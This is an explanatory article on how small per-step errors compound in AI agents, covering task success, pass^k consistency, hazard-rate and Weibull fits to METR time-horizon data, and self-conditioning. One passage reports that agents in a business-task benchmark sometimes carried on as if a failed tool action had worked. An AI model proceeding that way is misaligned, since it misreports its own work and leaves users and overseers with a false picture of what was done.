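# Reliability Thresholds and Error Compounding: When Steady Gains in Accuracy Make a Technology Suddenly Useful

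## Accuracy, reliability and usefulness

An assistant that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time, because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. If its accuracy improves to 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of such jobs without a mistake. Someone who checks single steps would hardly notice the improvement, because nearly all of them were already right, but someone who needs the whole job done now has a tool that usually works instead of one that usually fails.

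This multiplication, or error compounding, occurs whenever a machine takes over work with many parts, such as reading the digits of a postal code, transcribing speech, or driving a car across a city. Much of the recent discussion concerns language-model agents, programs in which a text-generating AI model also operates software to carry out a task. Compounding could let slow technical progress produce a fast change in what people can use a machine for. Whether it does depends on which of four often confused quantities one considers: accuracy on one step, success on a whole task, consistency over repeated attempts, or usefulness.

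### Accuracy on a step and success on a task

Per-step accuracy is the probability p that a system gets one step right, and the per-step error rate is 1 − p. The task success rate is the share of tasks in which the system gets every step right. In the opening example, p is 99% and the task success rate is 37%.

The division of a task into steps is partly a convention. *Humans are very reliable agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from roughly one death per 100 million miles on American roads, assumes that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, and calculates one fatal mistake in ten billion decisions. A reader objected in the comments that drivers make many more decisions than that, and that a further decision can correct most of the wrong ones. The objection is a good one, because any figure for accuracy per decision depends on a guess about the number of decisions per mile,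 even though deaths per mile are measured. The point about correction matters more, because a wrong step that somebody notices and repairs does not make the task fail.

Agents often fail at this kind of repair. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested language models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim. An attempt passed only if it left the company's records in the right state, with nothing missing or extra. They sorted the failed attempts of 14 models by type and classed about 80% as trouble with tools, where a lookup found nothing or the software refused an action, and the agent did not recover. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked.

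Longer tasks were harder in some of these comparisons but not all, so the success rate depends on more than the number of steps. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, the best performer on average, succeeded in 81% of attempts at retail tasks, which took 4.4 actions on average, and in 50% of attempts at travel bookings, which took 8.8. But it did better on a bank's internal IT requests (71%, with 6.7 actions) than on car insurance tasks (66%, with 4.7).

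### Consistency over repeated attempts

Consistency is the degree to which a system gets the same result when it repeats a task. The usual measure for agents is pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. It comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents deal with simulated customers. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

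If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k attempts from the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k from all the attempts. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, while pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. A programmer with a good automatic test for correct code can rely on pass@2, since the test will pick out the attempt that worked. When an agent handles refunds, each customer gets only one attempt, so pass^2 is the better estimate of how often two customers with the same request will both be served correctly.

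The two measures can differ widely for the same agent. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of all attempts, and on 47.5% of the tasks it succeeded all 20 times. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. The two models therefore differ by about nine points in average success but about thirty in consistency. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% of them every time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts a similar gap for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which succeeded in 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks but completed only 25% of the tasks in all eight attempts.

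These figures also contain some good news, because Claude Opus 5's failures must cluster on particular tasks. If it had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on about three tasks in 10,000, but it did so on nearly half of the tasks. The average success rate doesn't show this clustering. *Beyond pass@1* makes the same criticism of tests that report only a 50% success rate, because the agent may have a steady method, or it may succeed completely on some runs and fail catastrophically on others. If an agent always solves the same half of its tasks, users can learn which ones to give it, which they can't do if it has a 50% chance on every task.

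### Reliability, nines and hazard rates

Reliability is the most loosely used of these terms. In engineering, it ordinarily means the probability that a system does what its users require under stated conditions over a stated amount of work. AI researchers sometimes use the word more narrowly. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), for instance, treats average success as a measure of capability and uses "reliability" only for success on every repeated run.

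Others mean something broader. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear and automotive safety and divide reliability into four parts:

- consistency, as above;
- robustness, meaning that performance holds up when a tool fails or a user rephrases a request;
- predictability, meaning that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right;
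- safety, meaning a limit on the harm done when it fails.

Researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two standard tests. Accuracy rose quickly over those two years, but the overall reliability score improved only a little.

Slow progress on their score for consistent outcomes is compatible with fast progress in task success. For each task the score is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. It is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from always failing to succeeding half the time therefore loses consistency on this measure. The separation of reliability from accuracy is deliberate. *New Paper*, an accompanying essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, describes accuracy as being about the rate of failures and reliability as being about their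 nature.

Engineers measure reliability in nines. Each additional nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. VentureBeat quotes Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead self-driving software development at Tesla, as saying of a demonstration that works 90% of the time, "that's just the first nine." Rabanser and colleagues accept that the kind of failure would not matter if the success rate were high enough. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they put that rate at three to five nines.

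A count of nines also needs a unit. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives the official American figure for 2024 as 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. That is almost eight nines when measured per mile, and almost ten when measured per decision, using the LessWrong essay's guess of 100 decisions per mile.

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next step or minute, given no failure so far. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to fail in the third hour of a task as in the first, if it has not failed already. *Agent economics* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a constant hazard rate and a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, whose chance falls to about 25% for a two-hour task and about 6% for a four-hour task.

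### Usefulness

Usefulness is the net gain from having a machine do a task instead of a person, counting the value of correct results and the costs of running the machine, checking its work and repairing its failures. Unlike accuracy, it depends on where and how the machine is used as well as on the machine itself. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The difference is that a person reads the assistant's output before it takes effect.

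Two systems with identical success rates can also differ in how much harm their failures do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. An average success rate counts a misspelt name and a deleted database equally. This is one reason a rise in accuracy may not make a system proportionately more useful.

The break-even reliability is the success rate above which handing a task over is better than having a person do it. If a correct result saves an hour and a failure takes nine hours to fix, the break-even reliability is 90%.

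### Jumps, kinks and the question

"Suddenly" can describe either a jump, in which a quantity skips from one value to another, or a kink, in which the quantity stays continuous and only its growth rate changes abruptly.

In the break-even example, usefulness has a kink at 90% but no jump. Below 90%, a sensible owner leaves the machine switched off and gains nothing. At 90% the gain from using it is still zero, and at 91% it is six minutes per task. Infante's *When Will AI Transform the Economy?* describes a jump, using the example of a translation firm. While the machine's drafts still need correction, each book takes less labour than before, but the firm may translate more books and keep its translators busy. Once the drafts are good enough that nobody has to correct them, the labour per book drops abruptly to zero and the firm dismisses its translators.

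A steep rise differs from both of these. As the assistant in the opening example becomes more accurate, its success rate passes through every value between 37% and 90%, but an observer who tested it only before and after the improvement would still report a sudden jump.

The question is whether usefulness should improve smoothly if accuracy does. It matters most in forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Forecasters have argued for years about the "takeoff", the period in which such machines would go from minor to overwhelming importance. If usefulness grows smoothly, weaker systems will have changed a good deal of working life before the strongest ones exist, and governments and firms will have had some practice in adapting. If it jumps, a lack of change in the labour market one year is weak evidence about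 the next. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that poor reliability is one reason why agents have not rapidly affected employment. Forecasters who expect smooth growth and those who expect a jump can both accept that explanation and still disagree about what will happen once the machines become reliable.

Even smooth growth might give little warning. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. The AI part can grow steadily for years and still be too small to show up in the total. If a sector started at a thousandth of the size of the rest of the economy and tripled every year while the rest stood still, it would be less than 3% of the size of the rest after three years and 73% after six. Its growth rate would be constant, but most people would notice it only towards the end.

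People give two simple answers to the question. One is that they should expect sudden jumps in usefulness on long tasks. This view starts from the arithmetic of the 100-step job, where a slight gain in accuracy past some level takes a machine from being no good for long work to being able to do most of it, and whole occupations consist of long work. The view holds in practice only if errors are hard to repair and customers want the machine to do the entire job, with no person filling in the steps it gets wrong.

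The opposite answer is that every useful system has a slightly less useful predecessor, so people should not expect jumps. In the best-known version, *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds AGI, and that slightly worse machine will already transform the world. People help make this plausible by doing the steps a machine can't, because a machine that can handle a tenth of a job may then be worth about a tenth of a worker. The argument depends on a slightly less accurate machine being only slightly less useful.

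## How small errors compound over a long task

If a machine gets each step right with probability p, it completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. This formula is exact only under three assumptions, and people who disagree about compounding mostly disagree about those assumptions.

### The formula and its assumptions

In a two-step task, the chance of getting both steps right is the chance of getting the first right times the chance of getting the second right after a correct first step. If p is the chance of getting a single step right, this equals p × p when errors are independent, so that success on the first step does not change the odds on the second, and the error rate is constant, so that both steps are equally hard. Under the same assumptions, the chance of getting all n steps of a longer task right is p^n. This is the task success rate only if the machine cannot recover from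 a wrong step.

For a task of 100 steps, the formula gives these results:

| Per-step accuracy | Average number of errors in 100 steps | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

When errors are rare, the success rate p^n depends almost entirely on the average number of errors per task, m = n(1 − p), and is very close to exp(−m). A machine that averages one error per task completes about 37% of its tasks without an error, whether each task has 100 steps at a 1% error rate or 1,000 steps at 0.1%.

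### The longest task a machine can finish

Setting p^n equal to a required success rate s and solving for n gives the length of the longest task that the machine can do at that rate:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% per-step accuracy, the success rate falls to 50% when a task is about 69 steps long. At 99.9%, this length is about 693 steps. As long as errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles this length, and each additional nine of accuracy multiplies it by ten.

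The required success rate matters as much as the accuracy. Someone who needs 99% success instead of 50% is limited to tasks about 69 times shorter, because ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) is about 69. The accuracy p cancels out of this ratio, so the reduction is the same however accurate the machine is. Requiring 80% success shortens the tasks by a factor of only about three, and requiring 90% shortens them by a factor of between six and seven. If every minute of work contains the same number of steps, a machine that completes half of all eight-hour jobs will reach 99% success only on jobs of about seven minutes.

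### Shrinking gains in accuracy, growing tasks

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula for H to question the inference that further investment in language models will achieve little because added computing power raises scores on short tests by less and less. Their Proposition 1 is the formula above, under the same assumptions. From it they derive that a small gain in accuracy adds about 0.69 / (1 − p)² steps to the 50% length per unit of accuracy gained, so the same small gain adds about a hundred times as many steps when the error rate is ten times lower. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.1% increases the 50% length from 69 steps to 77, while raising accuracy from 99.8% to 99.9% increases it from 346 to 693.

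Sinha and colleagues then ask how accurate a machine would need to be on each step for its 50% length to keep doubling. If the length starts at one step and doubles every period, the accuracy after t periods must be 2^(−1/2^t). From the start through the fifth period, the accuracies are 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The gains shrink from 21 percentage points to 2, while the length grows from one step to 32. The researchers relate this to a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the 50% time horizon of the best models on software tasks was doubling about every seven months. They show that this kind of progress can continue even as the improvements on each step get smaller.

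The proposition shows that the two are compatible, not that one leads to the other. The error rate in this sequence comes close to halving in every period, and the algebra does not guarantee that engineers can keep that up. If accuracy instead crept towards a ceiling of 99%, the gains would also shrink, but the 50% length would never exceed 69 steps. The shrinking gains alone are not enough to tell these two cases apart. Plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale would be more informative, because steady halving appears as a straight line and a ceiling as a curve that flattens out.

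At high accuracies, the 50% length roughly doubles each time the error rate halves, from about 3 steps at 80% accuracy to 7 at 90% and 14 at 95%. Sinha and colleagues also describe the length as growing sharply beyond 80%, but the formula has no threshold there. The curve seems to take off because accuracies such as 99% and 99.9% sit very close together at the end of an axis that runs from 0% to 100%.

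The paper calls the analysis illustrative, and step accuracy did not stay constant in its experiments. Its economic conclusion also depends on whether an agent's value comes from the length of the tasks it can complete, which may be true because employers often pay people by the hour.

### LeCun's argument that language models are "doomed"

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same equation. He applied it to autoregressive language models, which write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and choose each based on the text so far. He pictures all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers as a small part of the tree. If each new token has a probability e of leaving that part, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is p^n with p = 1 − e. In his Harvard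 lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) calculate in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that a 1% error rate per token gives an over 86% chance of at least one wrong token in 200. They trace the worry about compounding errors to work from 2006 and 2010, some of it on machines that learn by imitating an expert. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, credits the best-known version of the argument to a 2022 paper by LeCun, who presented it on a slide at a New York University debate in March 2023.

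LeCun has become more explicit about one of the formula's assumptions, that errors are independent. His slides (LeCun, 2023) gave the formula without qualification, while LeCun (2025) added the words "assuming independence of errors" but kept the conclusion. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

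LeCun's argument is mathematically consistent with that of Sinha and colleagues. He holds the error rate fixed, so the success rate falls towards zero as the text grows, while they hold the success rate fixed, so the feasible length grows as accuracy improves. LeCun accepts that training can lower the error rate but holds that it cannot remove the problem. That is true of texts of unlimited length, but a user who wants 1,000 tokens would get a correct text about 90% of the time with an error rate of one in 10,000 tokens. "Doomed" is the right word only if the error rate stops falling while it is still too high for the texts people want, and if the model can't repair its errors.

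### Whether the model can repair its errors

In a comment on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, the writer Gwern pointed out that models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes write down a wrong result and then correct it. The chance of a wrong final answer therefore rises and then falls, which could not happen if errors only accumulated.

If this reply is right, e should count only the errors that the model fails to repair, because a text that contains a slip and its correction may still be a correct answer, in which case it never left LeCun's part of the tree. That makes e potentially much lower than the rate at which the model makes slips, so using the slip rate in the formula would give too pessimistic an estimate.

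Miranda proposes to test this by fitting a different model to data on success at various lengths, one in which a system is either on track or off track at each token and has some chance of recovering when off track. Suppose, for illustration, that it goes off track on 1% of the tokens it writes while on track, and recovers on 10% of those it writes while off track. In the long run it is on track about 91% of the time (0.10 / 0.11), however long the text gets. Without any recovery, it would have only a 37% chance of still being on track after 100 tokens. Miranda expects recovery to depend on a strict checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and would therefore compare systems with and without a checker before giving up on word-by-word generation. Bachmann and Nagarajan likewise point out that a model that is accurate at each step could be paired with a program that detects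 errors, goes back and tries again.

Repair works only if something detects the error. A participant in the LessWrong discussion had GPT-4 play chess against a strong chess program, and told it to describe the board, list three legal moves and check the chosen one before playing it. It played sensibly for more than twenty moves, then lost track of the position, listed three illegal moves, chose one and declared it legal. The check failed for the same reason as the move, though this was a single game with an old model. A model that writes token by token can't delete what it has written. It can only add a correction, which requires recognising the mistake. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still describes early errors that the model cannot roll back as the main weakness of generating text this way.

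Some errors need no repair. Bachmann and Nagarajan's version of the formula applies to a task where the model must match a single correct response token for token, so a harmless synonym would count as a failure. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) instead accepts any output within a set distance of a reference answer. For computer code, the distance can be the number of tests that the program fails. The number of wrong tokens becomes a weaker indicator of success as the standard becomes more tolerant.

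### Whether the error rate stays fixed

Suppose errors cannot be corrected, but the error rate varies along the text. The chance of success is then the product of (1 − e) over all the tokens, where e is each token's chance of being wrong given that all earlier tokens are correct. For small error rates, this is again close to exp(−m), where m is the sum of the error rates. The chance of success approaches zero as the text gets longer only if this sum grows without limit. If the error rate started at 1% and halved every 100 tokens, the sum would never exceed about 1.5, and the chance of a correct text would never fall below 23%. With a constant error rate of 1%, that chance would fall to 0.004% after 1,000 tokens.

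In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that real language behaves more like the first case. They divide tokens into a few "key" ones, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a large majority that grammar and the preceding text almost determine. If k of a text's n tokens are key, the chance that the whole text is correct is about (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k), where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and non-key tokens. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context, and they expect the error rate on the rest to approach zero as context builds up.

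If key tokens always make up 9% of a text, the chance of success still falls exponentially as the text gets longer, though about eleven times more slowly than if every token were key. To avoid exponential decay, the number of key tokens must grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, because even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical decisions. If the number stops growing, the risk of failure stops growing too. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one test. They also point out that current models write coherent text over many pages, but a low enough constant error rate would explain that equally well. At one error in 100,000 tokens, a text of 10,000 tokens would be free of errors 90% of the time.

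Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a case in which nearly all the risk is in one token. They gave models a map of several paths leading out from a central point and asked for the path to a stated goal. During training, the model sees the correct path up to each point and has to predict the next stop. After the first stop, it can do this by looking up the only onward connection, without considering the goal. It therefore learns to follow a path but not to choose one, and fails when predicting the first stop. A checker that makes the model try again can't uncover a good plan, because the model never learned one. This problem is more serious than compounding, and a shorter path would still require the same difficult choice.

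The error rate might also rise as a task goes on. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that any difference between a model's probabilities and those of real text makes the output less and less like the training data as it gets longer. Another replied that a text does not have to be one that a person would probably have written, as long as each step makes sense given the last. The first then conceded that the danger probably differs between abilities. A model can learn to recover from grammatical slips because the internet is full of slips followed by correct sentences, but scientists seldom publish the mistakes they corrected before finishing a paper.

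## Whether errors become more or less likely as a task goes on

The formula p^n assumes that an agent is as likely to fail late in a task as early in it. Tests of language models seem to contradict this in both directions. When researchers compare success rates on short and long tasks, the hazard rate appears to fall as a task goes on, but when they follow a model through a single run, its accuracy gets worse. Much of this conflict disappears once we account for some tasks being harder than others of the same length.

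### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked whether a constant hazard rate could explain METR's results on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. With a constant hazard rate, an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a human would take to do the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life.

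Under the model, an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work just by repeating the process, because it has to succeed on both days and the two probabilities multiply. Measuring a task by the time it takes a human also removes the need to count steps, because the model gives the same success rate for one 60-minute task as for six 10-minute tasks in a row.

If per-step accuracy is constant, the 80% time horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model on this test, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the first was about a quarter as long as the second. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given how noisy the estimates are. The exponential curve, which has one adjustable parameter, also fitted the results roughly as well as METR's curve, which has two,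 although he did not compare them formally.

If Ord's model is right and horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does. The 99% horizon reaches it about four years after the 50% horizon, and each additional nine of reliability takes another two years.

The constant-hazard model fits people less well. People who attempted METR's tasks succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. A constant hazard rate would then predict about 6% success on tasks of 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also noted that METR's curve averages over people of different abilities, and an average of several exponential curves falls more slowly than a single one.

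### Hamilton's Weibull curve

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, the next simplest model in survival analysis (the statistics of how long things last before they fail). It gives the success rate on a task of length t as

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale, and the shape parameter k (unrelated to the k in pass^k) determines how the hazard rate changes during the task. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises, as it does for an ageing machine. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls. At k = 0.6, for example, it drops by about a quarter whenever the time spent on the task doubles.

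Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that they were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most advanced models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him because, as he pointed out, a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

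Ord also observed that k had changed little as models improved. Newer models had a larger λ, which stretches the curve towards longer tasks without changing its shape. For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. The human value of k, 0.37, matches the results that had puzzled Ord, since a Weibull curve with that k and a 50% success rate at 1.5 hours gives a 22% success rate at 12 hours.

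The choice of curve matters most for users who need high reliability. The table compares three curves for an imaginary agent with a 50% time horizon of ten hours. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, and its slope is set here so that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve |
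|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 99% time horizon | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 6.1 minutes |
| Success rate on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The Weibull and logistic curves give matching predictions for the 40-hour task, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 12. Ord puts the difference at a factor of 20 for the curves fitted to the real data.

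The data do not show which curve is right. The logistic curve fitted slightly better in Hamilton's analysis, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) left out one family of similar tasks at a time and used each curve to predict the results on that family from the rest. The Weibull curve did about as well as most versions of the logistic curve. Ord concludes that time horizons at 99% reliability, which much useful work requires, are very uncertain.

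Flaws in the data may also partly explain the low values of k. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and these failures flatten the fitted curve. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, so some tasks listed as short are really long, and vice versa. Flatter curves have a lower k, so both problems make the hazard rate seem to fall faster than it does.

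### Errors within a single run

Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal tasks by making every step nearly the same. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total and report the result. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

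All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this result, much higher than the rate on the first turn. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline did not come just from carrying one mistake forward.

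With every turn, the conversation gets longer and accumulates more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the effects of length and mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, but three models with over 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, even in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

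Self-conditioning begins only after a first mistake, so it does not raise the hazard rate or change the success rate on tasks that a single mistake ruins. It matters when mistakes can be repaired or partial results have value, because each uncorrected mistake makes others more likely. The decline that occurs even with a correct history does raise the hazard rate, but in the largest models it was almost absent over 100 turns.

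Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, did not show self-conditioning in this experiment. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct results rather than likely continuations, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step or check their previous answers did not remove the effect. Deleting older turns helped, but that works only when, as here, the next step depends on nothing except the latest total.

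Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while models that answered without reasoning managed about six at most. (All of these models are from 2025.) If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. Their accuracy per addition would then be 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference of about 0.04 percentage points.

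It is less clear how far these results apply to ordinary work. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent tests. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that failed attempts in a model's context reduced performance by 10–20% across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks. The models tended to repeat errors with a similar structure, and external feedback did not eliminate the problem. The escape from self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed may therefore be limited to tasks like theirs, where a model can do the next addition without relying on how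 it did the earlier ones.

The pattern may also differ between models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measured the hazard rate directly in a role-play where a model has to go about 20 simulated minutes without eating a snack. GPT-4o-mini's hazard rate was low and nearly flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to give in during the first two or three minutes, and Llama 3.1 8B either early or after minute 14. This task has little in common with office work, but the result is a reason not to expect one value of k to describe every model.

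### Predicting long tasks from short ones

*Beyond pass@1* claims that success on long tasks falls faster than compounding predicts. The researchers ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, sorted by how long each would take a person. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks (up to five minutes). Treating a long task (30 minutes to two hours) as four short ones, they predicted a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, but observed 22%. For Mistral Nemo, they treated a medium task as two short ones and predicted 29%, but observed 12%.

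These two cases are not typical. If a long task is again treated as four short ones, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than predicted. A constant hazard rate per minute of human time would predict even less success, because a two-hour task is 24 times as long as a five-minute one. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of short tasks, so a constant rate would give it at most about 17% on tasks of two hours or more, but it succeeded on about 80% of them. Measured this way, the results resemble Hamilton's, with a hazard rate that seems to fall.

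Part of the reason is that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how many actions an agent needs. Some document-processing tasks that took people 45 to 60 minutes took an agent only four to eight actions, while software tasks of the same length took 15 to 25.

*Beyond pass@1* attributes the shortfalls to correlated errors, since an agent that has made one mistake is more likely to make another. But for a given error rate per step, this correlation makes an agent more likely to get every step right. If an agent gets each of two steps right 90% of the time, it gets both right 81% of the time when errors are independent, and 90% of the time when they always occur together. For success to fall below the rate expected from independent errors, later steps would have to be harder even for an agent that had made no mistakes.

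*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This is weak evidence for a rising hazard rate. The nine models were all small or old, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. More of the later steps therefore came after an error, which would lower accuracy even if the hazard rate were constant. The paper's projections are not reliable enough to use, because they put success over eight steps at 42%, while the stated accuracy of 61% per step would give about 2%.

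### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 5% chance of error at each step, and half are easy, with a 0.1% chance. The mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every task length, a single error makes a task fail, and the hazard rate is constant within each task. The table shows what an observer who could not tell the two kinds apart would see.

| Steps completed | Runs with no error so far | Share of these on hard tasks | Chance of error at the next step |
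|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 67% | 27% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 51% | 7% | 0.47% |
| 100 | 46% | 0.7% | 0.13% |

The hazard rate appears to fall by a factor of about 20 over 100 steps, although the agent never becomes more reliable on any given task. Runs on hard tasks fail early, so a growing share of the remaining runs are on easy tasks. Survival analysts call such differences in vulnerability frailty. In a human population, the frail tend to die first, so the death rate among the survivors can fall even if no individual's risk does.

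This effect could appear in METR's data because each task has only one length, so the curve compares different tasks rather than early and late stages of the same task. Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao shows that, under a standard model of frailty, a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any k of 0.6 or more within individual tasks, including values that mean a constant or rising hazard rate. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard rate on tasks of varying difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's values for the leading models.

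Repeated runs of the same task help show whether tasks differ greatly in difficulty, because such differences would make the runs' results agree more often. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian in which every run had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate whether the hazard rate rises, falls or stays constant during a task. If the rate is constant, two separate runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the success rate on two-hour tasks. If the rate rises, the second hour of a long run is riskier than a fresh first hour, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the success rate on tasks of less than two hours.

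For five leading models in an earlier release of METR's data, the corresponding task was less than twice as long, which suggests a rising hazard rate. Runs launched together may share faults and so agree too often, which would bias the estimate towards a rising rate. However, the result held for pairs of runs from different batches. In a later release, whether the hazard rate appeared to rise depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

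This reading still depends on two assumptions that cannot be verified from the data: that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a two-hour task. Zhao accepts that the result might instead arise because the time a task takes humans is only a loose measure of its difficulty. Settling the matter would require experiments that vary the length of a single task, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running total.

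METR's curve is therefore not good evidence that agents become more reliable as they work. A constant hazard rate within each task is still a reasonable starting assumption. When evidence from single runs contradicts it, that evidence more often suggests that the rate rises than that it falls. The combined curve is still useful for predicting average success on a similar mix of tasks. In the example above, a user who has checked that the first 50 steps are right can reasonably expect fewer errors from then on, because the task is probably one of the easy ones.

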